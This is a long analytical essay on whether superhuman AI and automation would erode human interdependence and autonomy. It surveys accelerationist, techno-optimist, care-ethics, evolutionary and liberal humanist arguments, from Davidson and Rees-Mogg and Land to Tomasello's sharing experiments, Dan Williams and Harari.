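In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American financier James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, applied a similar idea to the state. They expected electronic money to take transactions out of governments' reach early in the twenty-first century (Kaza, 1998). According to Kirkus Reviews, they also expected that states would be unable to tax assets once people could easily move them across borders. Publishers Weekly found the forecast unconvincing and described the "Sovereign Individuals" whom the book advised on tax shelters as an information elite. The investor Peter Thiel claims to have read the book just before starting PayPal, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the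 sovereign individuals*.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's prediction relies on competition between states. States do compete, and governments have cut their headline corporate tax rates since 1997. But taxes in rich countries still come to about a third of national income, as they did then, because most people's jobs and houses stay where they are. Even if the prediction had been right, the change would have freed people with movable wealth and left everyone else with less money for schools and doctors.

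### What accelerationists expect to survive

The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" around 2010 for a view he opposed, that the way to get beyond capitalism is to intensify it. People who now accept the label want faster technological or capitalist development but disagree about what will be left afterwards.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism in *Machinic Desire* (1993) as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from human resources, and in *Meltdown* (1994) he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Competition drives the process, as in Dean Ball's example of the company that barely needs people. It affects states too, since one that restrains its firms falls behind one that doesn't. Other writers who describe this process usually want to stop it, but Land welcomed it, and he had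 as little regard for the self-governing individual as for the community.

Competition explains why a firm or country finds it hard to slow down alone, but it doesn't show that rivals can't slow down together. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they kept to the agreement even though the manufacturers were rivals. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, which superhuman AI might not, so the case is evidence only that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves. Land's later politics also seems hard to reconcile with his early essays. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he favoured states that operate like companies and that dissatisfied residents can leave. This requires individuals who can choose and whom some state wants to attract.

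Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, left-wing theorists working in Britain, shared Land's interest in technology but wanted people to control it. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they complained that capitalism had broken Keynes's promise of short working hours. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and an end to the work ethic. They argued that a right to do something is worth little without the means to do it, so people have to create freedom together. A worker with a basic income can refuse a bad employer but depends on fellow citizens to keep paying for it, a kind of dependence Srnicek and Williams did not object to.

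Srnicek and Williams cited estimates that machines could do between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs. These estimates cover only what is technically possible. Employers may still prefer people if wages are low, which is partly why they demanded automation rather than treating it as inevitable. The estimates also don't cover whether citizens would share the proceeds, and workers replaced by machines can no longer strike for a share.

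Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers. The best known, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and markets are good at this, and that people shouldn't stand in the way. Many supporters want individuals to have powerful tools and few regulators, much as May did. But the founding notes express no particular loyalty to biological life, so individuals matter in the theory only as long as they help the process. Even if physics has this tendency, that wouldn't give anyone a reason to assist it.

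In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and listed him among the movement's patron saints, but reversed his conclusion, insisting that the machine "works for us". Andreessen expects individuals, markets and human work to survive. His favourite evidence is falling prices, and he wants every physical good to become as cheap as a pencil, which nobody minds lending and not getting back. He doesn't go as far as Hume, who thought such plenty would make property pointless.

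He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value and that the rest goes to society. Such gains can make people much richer without making them independent. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to the teacher and costs her 2, a gain of 98, while her next best option would give her a gain of 20. Her dependence on the seller is 78, the amount she would lose without the service. If the price falls to 1, her dependence rises to 79. Falling prices make people less dependent on a seller only if someone else offers something nearly as good.

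Andreessen argues that technology has raised wages for three hundred years and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever the technology. Economists can test the claim about comparative advantage with models. The history is good evidence against the idea that machines always impoverish workers, but no machine in that period could outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

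He concedes that machines take some choices away from people, but argues that abundance more than makes up for this by giving them the freedom to create their own lives. He offers no evidence that the gain outweighs the loss.

Andreessen also opposes a basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state" when "man was meant to be useful". But people are mostly useful to someone else, so his proud, productive individual depends on other people having a use for him. If superhuman AI ended that, the individual would fail by Andreessen's own standard, however cheap goods became. Srnicek and Williams might add that a worker who can't afford to leave her employer is already as dependent on him as Andreessen fears people would become on the state.

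### Whether love scales

Part of Andreessen's case for markets comes from the libertarian economist David Friedman. Andreessen writes that people do things for others for love, for money or because of force, and that "love doesn't scale". He thinks force has failed, so he concludes that the economy should run on money.

Friedman made a more careful claim in *The Machinery of Freedom*. By "love" he meant sharing another person's ends, whether out of affection or because both people see the same good. He thought this works for complicated purposes in very small groups, such as families, and among large numbers of people if the purpose is simple enough for them all to agree on. It fails when a complicated purpose needs many people. His own book needed typesetters, loggers, pulp-mill workers and a thousand others, so he relied on trade, like the buyer of Smith's woollen coat.

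In this version, love does work on a large scale when the purpose is simple. Many countries get their blood supply from unpaid donors, and Wikipedia's volunteers have written millions of articles. Friedman could fairly reply that an encyclopedia's purpose is simple even though the work is intricate, but that still leaves a great deal that people can do without payment.

Friedman thought trade was necessary because a book took thousands of people to produce. If superhuman AI and capable robots cut the trees, made the paper and set the type, an author could produce one alone, with no loggers to pay. The purposes that still needed other people would mostly be small and complicated, such as raising a child, or large and simple, such as making sure that nobody starves. By Friedman's own account, love is enough for both. His argument therefore supports a market society only while production needs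 many strangers. After that, it supports interdependence among friends and family, and perhaps in a few simple projects that everyone shares.

People could also still use force, because someone who no longer needs to trade with strangers may still want their land. Andreessen writes that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise raise armies and start religions. He doesn't explain what would divert those people once they had no role in the market.

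### Successors, and a defensive dissent

Some advocates of advanced AI see how people will live together as a temporary question. The American AI analyst Daniel Faggella hopes that humanity will create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that it ought to decide the future in our place. He has proposed consciousness as one condition for such a successor. David Shapiro, who says he used to believe that humanity was only a stepping stone, summarises Faggella in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as arguing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. On this view, the loss of human interdependence and autonomy wouldn't count as failure.

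The supporting evidence is that machines have long been overtaking people. Telescopes detect things too distant for the eye, hydraulic machines push harder than hundreds of labourers, and computers are learning to reason. Shapiro accepts all this and expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters. But he objects that their superior ability doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the cosmos, and he asks by what standard humanity would count as unworthy. This seems right, because being better at something doesn't entitle anyone to what others have.

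Shapiro is less convincing when he argues that replacement is unlikely because nobody would pay for it ("No AI God will get investors"). Investors could bring it about just by funding AI that does accounts, then AI that manages firms, and so on. He raises this possibility himself, as a series of small compromises over generations, but says only that he isn't convinced. He suggests, more hopefully, that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human form, because many like being human.

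Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, dissents from within the techno-optimist camp. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but he denied that whatever earns the most profit will lead to good outcomes. He proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and encryption.

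Buterin's argument is partly about dependence. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector and have to accept its terms. Better defences make the protector less necessary, so small communities can cooperate without submitting to anyone. Buterin wants people to stay interdependent while governing themselves, and he treats superintelligent AI as a danger to both. He worries that people might live comfortably under it as something like pets. Wilde made the same complaint about life under kind authority.

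Vaccines and encryption offer some support for Buterin's view, since they have protected people without giving them much power over others. But AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a program that finds flaws in software helps both the defender who wants to repair them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin suggested making AI users, and perhaps developers and deployers, liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Despite his commitment to decentralisation, he considered a centrally controlled version of this, in which the largest AI computers would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week.

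### Dependence on whoever owns the AI

Apart from Land and the advocates of successors, these writers mostly promise that individuals will be freer. The main objection is that people may become independent of their neighbours only by depending on whoever owns the AI. Wilde described an early version of this problem in his example of a factory owner who keeps everything his machine makes.

A person's total dependence can fall while one party's power over her grows. Suppose a teacher depends on thirty people, including her doctor and her plumber, by 40 units each. One firm's AI and robots then replace them all, but she depends on the firm by only 10 units for each service because some of the old trades survive. Her total dependence has fallen from 1,200 to 300. But nobody used to have more than 40 units of power over her, and the firm has 300 because it can cut off every service at once. Her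 doctor also needed patients, whereas a firm with a hundred million customers would lose almost nothing if she left.

Andreessen would point to competition. He thinks markets prevent monopolies, whose motto he gives as "We don't care, because we don't have to." The teacher could easily leave any AI provider if five firms sold equally good AI and she could take her records with her. But as Siddarth and Nabben argue in *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, advanced AI tends to concentrate in a few hands because it requires so much data, computing and capital.

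Many accelerationists and decentralisers therefore favour open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy without asking permission. The developer can't raise the price of that copy, read what its owner types into it or switch it off. In the opening section's example, the doctors had retired and the teacher depended by 90 on a monopolist whose AI was worth 110 to her. If she could run an open model worth 95 on her own computer, she would depend on the monopolist by only 15.

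This is a good reply, and it may work well for medical advice or chemistry lessons. It works less well where people compete. If the teacher's landlord takes her to court with an AI worth 110, her own AI, worth 95, may not help her much, because a lawsuit depends on who argues better. Subtracting her outside option doesn't capture this, since her AI gets less useful as his improves.

People who own their copy of an AI model still depend on suppliers. A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, and the largest open models need far more computing power than most homes have. The teacher's copy will go on working, but its developer can decide not to publish the next version. Owning a copy is better than needing permission for every use, but it doesn't make her self-sufficient. Open models are also available to May's extortionists, and developers can't recall a criminal's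 copy any more than they can recall hers.

People could also own larger machines together, through a city or a cooperative, which is closer to what Wilde, Srnicek and Williams had in mind. The teacher would then need her neighbours to pay their share of the electricity, choose honest managers and attend meetings.

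## Morality without mutual reliance, 1982 to 2026

Oscar Wilde and Marc Andreessen both assumed that people would govern themselves well once machines had freed them from toil. Since the 1980s a number of philosophers, many of them feminists, have argued that people depend on others to become able to govern themselves, and that moral theory goes wrong when it starts with healthy adults who meet as strangers. If they are right, a society in which machines took over what people do for each other might no longer produce the free individuals Wilde hoped for.

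### How dependence produces autonomy

The American psychologist Carol Gilligan began the debate with *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles of justice at the top. One of his tests was a story about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that would save her. Jake, aged eleven, thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than property. Amy, also eleven, worried that Heinz would go to prison and that his wife might fall ill again when he couldn't get her more. She wanted him to talk to the druggist or borrow the money. Kohlberg's system placed her a full stage below Jake. Gilligan thought Amy was instead answering the question of how people who depend on each other can avoid getting hurt.

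Gilligan linked this way of reasoning with women, though she didn't claim that only women use it. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the available studies in 2000 and found only small differences between the sexes. But the "ethics of care" that philosophers developed from Gilligan's work doesn't depend on a difference between the sexes. Its central claim is that looking after particular people creates obligations that no agreement between strangers can explain.

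The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay wrote about the people such agreements leave out. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and has needed care all her life. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay pointed out that everyone starts out helpless and that many become helpless again through illness or old age. Adults can meet as independent equals only because somebody once fed and washed each of them. The people who do this work become dependent too, since a woman who looks after a disabled child all day can't easily earn a living. By the measure in the opening section, her outside option gets worse, and whoever supports her gains power over her.

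Kittay called her remedy *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Nobody expects the baby to repay anyone. The rest of society owes the mother support because everyone in it once needed the same care. Reciprocity runs along a chain instead of back and forth between two people. One of Gauthier's bargainers would have a reason to leave the chain as soon as he had grown up and bought a robot that could care for him in old age.

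Robots could also help carers a great deal. A robot that lifted, washed and fed people day and night would let many carers sleep, take a job or leave a bad husband, which would partly answer Kittay's complaint about how society treats them. It wouldn't affect her claim that Sesha matters because she, like everyone, is some mother's child. That doesn't depend on what Sesha can do or who looks after her.

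Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher, explained more fully how dependence leads to autonomy. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he complained that moral philosophers write about the sick and disabled as "them", when illness and disability happen to nearly everybody. He then described how a child becomes an "independent practical reasoner". She has to learn to stand back from her desires and ask whether she has good reason for them, to imagine several different futures for herself, and to know herself well enough to judge which are realistic. To learn this, she needs other people to refuse her things, ask her why she wants them, and tell her when she is fooling herself, without making their affection depend on how clever or pretty she is.

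MacIntyre thought adults still need this. People make mistakes about their own motives that a friend or colleague can see more easily, as the chemistry teacher's brother saw what she had missed about their father's eyesight. Their father's case also shows why MacIntyre didn't think of care as an exchange. He raised his daughter when she could offer him nothing, and neither of them could have known then whether he would need ten years of help in old age or none. Nobody can settle such terms in advance, so the arrangement works only if people give what others need without tracking what they are owed.

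In 2000 the Australian philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited *Relational Autonomy*, a collection that gave this family of views its name. Some of these philosophers make only a causal claim, that people learn from others how to govern themselves. The teacher can question her doctor about a steroid cream partly because her parents took her questions seriously when she was six. Others make a stronger claim, that autonomy partly consists in having the right relationships. Marina Oshana argued that a contented slave isn't autonomous, even if he has thought carefully about his life and approves of it, because his master can overrule him at any moment.

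The difference matters for AI. If relationships only cause autonomy, a good enough machine might do so too. It could refuse a child sweets, ask for her reasons and correct her mistakes, perhaps more patiently than a tired father, provided its makers didn't design it mainly to please her. On Oshana's view, who controls the machine would matter more than how well it teaches. Someone who depends on a single firm for everything could lose her autonomy even if the firm never interferes.

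There is good evidence that early relationships have large effects, but none that only humans can provide them. In the early 2000s, researchers in Bucharest randomly chose which of 136 young children in Romanian orphanages would go to foster families. At four and a half, the foster group had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. But IQ doesn't measure autonomy, and the orphanages gave children very little attention of any kind, so the result can't show how a child would do with a machine that paid attention to her all day.

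### Tomasello's two steps

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that dependence shaped the moral psychology of the whole species. He summarised the theory in *The Origins of Human Morality* (Scientific American, 2018). Biologists had usually explained kindness by shared genes or the exchange of favours, but Tomasello thought these explanations didn't account for the feeling that one *ought* to help and be fair.

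The first step in Tomasello's account is joint foraging. Apes look for food in small parties, but each individual grabs what it can. About two million years ago the climate became cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys began competing with early humans for food. Some humans may have turned to scavenging. Tomasello's best guess is that by about 400,000 years ago they got most of their food by hunting and gathering together, and a person who couldn't find a partner went hungry. People avoided partners who were incompetent or who hogged the spoils, so evolution favoured those who cooperated well.

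Two people who hunted antelope together had to learn two roles, chasing and spearing. Either person could take either role, and each role's standards applied to whoever filled it. Tomasello thinks this is how people came to see a partner as their equal, with an equal claim to the meat. Partners also committed to doing their part, and accepted that anyone who broke the commitment would deserve blame. A hunter who let his partner down could then blame himself, which Tomasello considers the origin of guilt. He calls the result a *second-personal morality*, a set of obligations that equal partners owe each other and can demand of each other.

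The second step came more than 200,000 years ago, when human groups grew and began to compete with each other. People now depended on a whole group for defence, and they had to recognise members they didn't know personally by how they talked, cooked and behaved. So it became important to do things the group's way and to teach children to do the same. The group turned the partners' expectations into norms about how anyone should treat anyone else. Tomasello thinks this is why morality seems objective to people, as though it didn't depend on what any particular partner wants.

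Much of this history is conjecture, because obligations don't leave fossils. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the American anthropologist Sarah Hrdy offered a different conjecture, that humans became unusually cooperative because mothers needed other people's help to raise their slow-growing, demanding infants. Her account is closer to Kittay's concerns than to the antelope hunt. If people learned to cooperate by raising babies, their moral feelings may have less to do with producing food, and a machine that produces all the food would threaten those feelings less.

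### Marbles, ropes and grapes

Tomasello supports his first step by comparing young children with chimpanzees. In the best-known comparison, *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), Hamann, Warneken and colleagues put 24 pairs of two- and three-year-olds in front of a closed box with a board inside. A rope came out at each end, and both children had to pull to bring the board within reach. Two marbles lay at each end of the board, and the children wanted them for a game. As the board moved, one marble rolled across, leaving three within one child's reach and one within the other's. In a "no-work" condition, the same children found the marbles already divided three and one.

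The lucky child handed over a marble more often when the two had worked together. In the first trial of each condition, six pairs shared after working together but not after the windfall, and no pair did the opposite.

The lucky child may have shared only because they thought the marble that rolled across still belonged to the other child. So in a second study, with 72 pairs, Hamann and colleagues started with all four marbles in one bunch. They also added a "parallel-work" condition, in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds shared more after pulling together than in either of the other conditions, so effort alone didn't explain the sharing. Two-year-olds' sharing no longer differed between conditions.

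A child might also share to make sure that her partner would pull again next time. In the third study, each pair of three-year-olds played once, after showing that they understood there would be no more marbles. Sharing evened out the marbles in nine of the twelve pairs who had worked together and three of the twelve who had worked side by side. These children shared even though they no longer needed their partners for the task. But each pair came from the same kindergarten, so a child who kept three marbles would still have to play with her partner the next morning.

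Twelve chimpanzees did a similar task in adjoining rooms, with grapes on a see-saw. When either animal could tip the see-saw, the one with fewer grapes took the disputed grape in 63 per cent of trials, and the one with more never gave it to its partner. When only the one with more could reach the grape, that animal took it in 98 per cent of trials. In the last version, that animal couldn't get the grape for itself, yet it gave the grape away in only 17 per cent of trials. Working together made no significant difference in any version.

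*Young children share the spoils after collaboration* (Warneken, Lohse and colleagues, 2011) found that three-year-olds mostly shared equally after working together, even when one could easily have taken everything. *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way* (Melis, Schneider and Tomasello, 2011) again found that chimpanzees shared no differently after joint and individual work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Tomasello co-wrote all three papers.

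Other researchers doubted parts of the comparison. In Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash*, Hamann answered a concern about the chimpanzee test by saying that the animals thoroughly understood how to use the device. Their behavior in training supports her, since they often tipped food into the next room when they could walk round and eat it. Another concern was that the children got marbles while the chimpanzees got food. According to Discover's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, the study's researchers replied that children in an earlier experiment had shared both kinds of reward alike, and that they were certainly eager to keep the marbles when they hadn't collaborated.

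Two later findings are harder to answer, and they make it less likely that the rope experiment shows a simple difference between all humans and all chimpanzees. In 2018 Liran Samuni and colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast were more likely to get meat if they had joined the hunt, regardless of how much they begged, so captive chimpanzees pulling ropes may be a poor guide to how the species behaves. In 2015 Marie Schäfer, Tomasello and colleagues compared German children with children from two African societies. The German children divided rewards according to how much each partner had contributed, while the African children paid little or no attention to contribution. Neither result shows that Hamann and colleagues were wrong about German three-year-olds.

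The experiment also differs from modern life. The anthropologist Kim Hill told Science News that sharing in present-day foraging groups is often an exchange, such as berries for firewood, between people who haven't worked on a task together. The chemistry teacher and the bus driver haven't worked together either. They work in parallel, like the children who mostly kept their marbles, yet each pays taxes for the other's hospital. If Tomasello is right, they do so because of the norms of a large group, which are the second step in his account.

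### When the partner is a machine

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, explored what this theory might mean for AI in *The Robotic Disruption of Morality* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). On this theory, people came to see each other as partners who can make demands because they needed each other to get things done. Danaher asked what happens when people mostly get things done with machines. He thought the answer depends less on what the machines are than on what people take them to be.

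Suppose an AI marks the teacher's exam papers and fails a pupil who should have passed. If the teacher sees the AI as a tool, like a hammer, she will blame the exam board that chose it. Danaher thought morality would hardly change if people saw AI this way, because they would still be dealing with the people behind the tools.

If she sees the AI as an independent agent with beliefs and intentions like her own, she can resent it as she would a careless colleague, and perhaps demand an apology. That would be strange, but her moral habits would still work. Danaher expected the most trouble if she sees the AI as acting independently but having a mind quite unlike hers, or no mind at all. She couldn't sensibly trust it to do its duty or blame it when it failed, and there would be no person controlling it to blame instead. He added that some people might welcome this because they dislike blame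 and punishment.

He considered the robots of 2019 partly tools and partly agents, and cited the argument over who is responsible when a self-driving car or a robotic weapon kills someone. Some want to hold the makers and users responsible as usual, while a minority would treat the machine as an agent.

A reader of the blog objected that people have always worked with animals, which are also something between a tool and an agent, and morality has survived. Danaher admitted that this might "put paid" to the idea that such partners do much damage. He gave in too easily, because no animal has ever been able to replace most of a person's human partners. A shepherd can't reason with his dog about fairness, but he still needs other people to buy the wool, mend the roof and treat his illnesses.

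The same point counts against Danaher's view that tools are harmless. If one of Tomasello's hunters had a rifle, he could kill the antelope by himself. He wouldn't mistake the rifle for a partner, and he would still blame people rather than guns. But he would no longer need the man who used to chase the antelope towards him, and on Tomasello's theory, needing that man taught him to share.

### Williams's argument

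Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, thinks people should worry mainly about tools. His *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* began as a ten-minute speech for a general audience. He warned readers not to expect much rigour but called it an accurate summary of his views. The argument, with the steps between its claims filled in, runs roughly as follows.

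1. Machines far more intelligent than any human are possible, and advanced AI will transform society within decades.
2. Its most important effects will come from tools that serve people's interests, rather than from agents that threaten human survival.
3. These tools, together with robots, will meet most needs better than other people can.
4. People rely on each other mainly because they can't meet those needs in any other way.
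5. So people will come to rely on each other much less.
6. How well people treat each other depends on that reliance, so they will treat each other worse.

For the first premise, Williams argues that humans are only "one species of African ape", so there is no reason to think that human minds are anywhere near the limit of intelligence. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't establish when it will arrive. In *Will AI Change Everything?*, he expects the transformation to take several decades. In late 2026, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us* that it would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. He also said that there was enormous uncertainty at almost every level.

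Mounk put to him Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, because firms and institutions change slowly. AI can translate books, for instance, but Mounk said that practically no publisher used it for that. Slow adoption would delay the outcome Williams predicts, but it would seriously weaken his conclusion only if some of the obstacles were permanent, such as laws that require a human doctor or readers who insist on a human translator.

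The second premise separates Williams from people who fear that AI will kill everyone. He accused them of treating AI as an alien species, though he told Mounk that nobody should dismiss their worry completely. He said that even well-behaved AI would leave the world "radically, radically different". His idea that a tool could serve human interests "too well" makes sense if the harm comes from many separate choices. The teacher asks her AI about the exam rules because it answers faster than her colleague, and her colleague does the same. Each saves ten minutes, but after a few years neither knows the other well enough to ask for help when her father has a fall.

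The third premise also depends on cheap robots and wide access. Williams expects autonomous robots to come later than disembodied superintelligence, so by his own account material interdependence should outlast much of cognitive interdependence.

Kittay and MacIntyre would mostly object to the fourth premise, which assumes that people have needs that others happen to satisfy. They think other people help form the person who has the needs. Parents, for example, help shape what their child wants. The premise is more plausible for adults dealing with strangers, and it is probably true of the teacher and her bus driver. But even among adults, it doesn't account for whatever part of a friendship only that friend can provide.

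Williams's forecast may still be right despite this objection. Even if people need each other to become good reasoners, they could stop relying on each other and become worse ones. MacIntyre's theory would then explain why the decline was bad without giving any reason to think it wouldn't happen.

### Can a norm outlive the need behind it?

The sixth step argues that people learned to be fair because they needed each other, so they will stop being fair when the need ends. As it stands, this doesn't follow, because a trait can outlast the conditions that produced it. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and it has survived contraception. If natural selection gave humans a sense of fairness, as Tomasello believes, removing that sense would take a great many generations.

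But a disposition can last while the circumstances that trigger it become rare. In the rope experiment, three-year-olds who had more than their partner shared mostly after the two had pulled together. If AI and robots made everything, goods would reach people as the marbles did in the no-work condition, already there and unevenly divided. People could keep the same sense of fairness but rarely have occasion to feel it. This seems to me a stronger argument for the sixth step than the appeal to origins alone.

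Older children give more grounds for hope. Hamann and colleagues note that from about age five to seven, children begin to divide windfalls more equally too. Teaching and growing up probably extend fairness beyond the situation that first brings it out. But these children were still growing up among adults who needed each other and therefore had reason to teach them to share.

People may also keep creating the trigger themselves by choosing to collaborate. Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate*, found that children would rather work with a partner than alone, while chimpanzees had no such preference. People don't need a choir or a five-a-side football team to survive, but both involve roles, joint effort and occasional justified complaints about members who don't turn up. If people with superhuman AI spent more time on such activities,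 they would get plenty of practice in treating partners as equals, though mainly partners they had chosen.

People can also have reasons to follow norms that don't depend on needing each other. Tomasello took the idea of second-personal morality from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who used it in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) to explain what justifies obligations rather than how they evolved. Darwall argued that if a man is standing on a woman's foot, she has the authority to demand that he move because they are both free and rational persons, whether or not she is useful to him. If people obey norms for reasons like this, the end of mutual need gives them no reason to stop. Tomasello thinks people internalise norms in a similar way, with each person judging herself and justifying her lapses by standards she regards as "ours".

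He also warns that these standards fit small or uniform groups best, and that people readily exclude outsiders from "we". A norm might therefore stay fully in force among friends but stop protecting strangers.

Norms can outlive their material causes. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) found that descendants of societies that traditionally farmed with the plough still hold less equal views about women and work, even among the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States. The plough takes more upper-body strength than the hoe, so it favoured men in the fields. Few of these descendants have ever used one, so parents evidently pass on norms long after the original reason has gone, including norms that most people would be better off without. But men in a modern city lose nothing by holding old-fashioned opinions about women's work, whereas being fair to strangers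 who are of no use to you always means giving something up.

Evidence on the other side comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran it in fifteen small-scale societies, mostly in the late 1990s. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families traditionally produced most of what they needed themselves, proposers offered 26 per cent on average, and the other players almost always accepted. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who go out in large crews, offered more than half. Across the fifteen societies, people tended to offer more where they gained more from working with others outside the family and traded more in markets. The sample was small, and the researchers ranked the societies partly by their own judgement. The comparison is also better evidence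 of how sharing with strangers begins than of whether it lasts once people stop relying on each other, because the Machiguenga hadn't lost the habit and may never have had much reason to acquire it.

Better evidence would come from following the same communities as their members stopped needing each other. If people still kept promises to strangers who could neither help nor harm them, when nobody was watching and it meant giving something up, that would count against Williams. It would support him if they kept promises only when they could expect punishment for breaking them or a return for keeping them. Their children's behavior would be more informative, since the adults may only be acting out of habit. Researchers would also need to know whether the communities still traded with outsiders, who might be keeping the old norms alive.

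Experimenters could start smaller by repeating the rope task with a robot pulling one end, then seeing whether a child shares her marbles with another child who stood by and wasn't needed. A commenter on Danaher's post suggested studying children who grow up giving orders to smart speakers, which obey without question. If these children shared less than others after working with a human partner, that would suggest the disposition to share was weakening. If they shared just as much with a partner but kept more from a bystander, the disposition would be intact, and the concern would be how rarely they had a partner.

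## Liberal humanist answers, 2015 to 2026

Even if people no longer felt they owed strangers anything, institutions might still protect those strangers. A judge doesn't have to like the chemistry teacher, or need her lessons, to give her a fair hearing. *Liberal humanism* is the view that individual human beings are the source of value and authority, and that institutions such as rights, markets and democracy protect them. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that this protection could fail once governments and employers no longer need most people. Several humanists have given reasons to expect a better outcome, or at least to try for one.

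### Harari's three threats

Harari published *Homo Deus* in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. In a passage that appears in The Philippine Star's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), he suggested that three practical developments might make the belief in every person's unique value obsolete this century. All three are predictions. Readers may be tempted to draw conclusions from each about what people deserve, but those conclusions need a separate argument.

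| Threat | Claim about fact | Tempting conclusion about justification |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their usefulness | Machines work and fight better than people, so governments and employers stop attaching much value to them | Someone who is of no use has a weaker claim to care or a vote |
| People matter only in the mass | Institutions still need people collectively, but algorithms make each person's own choices unimportant | A person's choices deserve respect only if nobody else knows her better |
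| Only an elite keeps its value | A few people upgrade their bodies and minds, and the rest become surplus | Equal rights depend on roughly equal abilities |

In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on Edge, Harari suggested that governments might stop providing medicine for everyone if armies and employers no longer needed most people, though he called this a possibility, not a prophecy. Current spending doesn't fit a simple version of the idea, since rich countries spend far more on health care for a retired person than for a young worker or soldier. But retired people vote, and the workers who pay for their treatment expect to grow old themselves. It would be harder to explain why the owners of AI should pay for people whose position they never expect to share.

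Harari's claim about individual choice is more about justification. In a 2018 interview for Talks at Google, he said liberal democracy rests on an eighteenth-century idea of free will, which is why liberals say the voter knows best and the customer is always right. He thinks those mottoes lose their basis if choices aren't free or an algorithm can make better ones.

In *Homo Deus* he cited a study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015), who gave 86,220 Facebook users a personality questionnaire. A program then tried to predict their answers from the pages they had "liked". With ten likes it did better than a colleague, with 150 better than a relative, and with 300 better than a husband or wife. That is a striking result about how replaceable other people's judgement may be. But the researchers mostly marked the program against what the users said about themselves, so for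 the most part the study couldn't show that it knew them better than they did. (Likes did predict a few other things, such as drug use, better than the questionnaire.)

Liberals also have a reason to respect people's choices even when someone else knows better. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. He thought that people develop their judgement, like a muscle, by using it. An AI that chose the teacher's career perfectly would defeat the argument from knowledge but wouldn't affect this one.

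In an excerpt on Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus* page, Harari also warned that a superhuman caste might treat ordinary people no better than nineteenth-century Europeans treated Africans. Hume had used a similar example to show what happens when one group believes itself far superior to another. The comparison fits an elite that exploits people better than one that has no use for them, since the Europeans wanted African labour as well as African land. A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books' *World Politics* draws this distinction, writing that people used to revolt against an elite that exploited them and now revolt against one that doesn't need them.

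If AI outperforms the best humans, it may outperform upgraded humans too. The elite's power would then come from what it owned, and better brains would matter less. Better brains wouldn't justify extra rights either. UK Human Rights Blog's *No more human rights?* (2016) describes humanism as treating everybody's feelings and experiences as equally valuable because they are human. Some people can already hear, remember or calculate much better than others, and democracies don't give them extra votes.

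The threats also affect interdependence and autonomy differently. People who lose their usefulness come to depend on others who no longer need them. People who matter only collectively may still be needed as taxpayers, customers or sources of data, but they no longer govern themselves. If an elite is upgraded, interdependence might survive only among a few thousand people.

Some individualists think Harari is too pessimistic about work. New Ideal, the Ayn Rand Institute's journal, complains that he overlooks entrepreneurs, who create jobs for themselves by finding something new to trade with others. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only existing jobs. But superhuman AI would presumably be better than people at finding those opportunities too, and entrepreneurs can't stay in business without people to trade with.

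### Freedom from need and freedom from control

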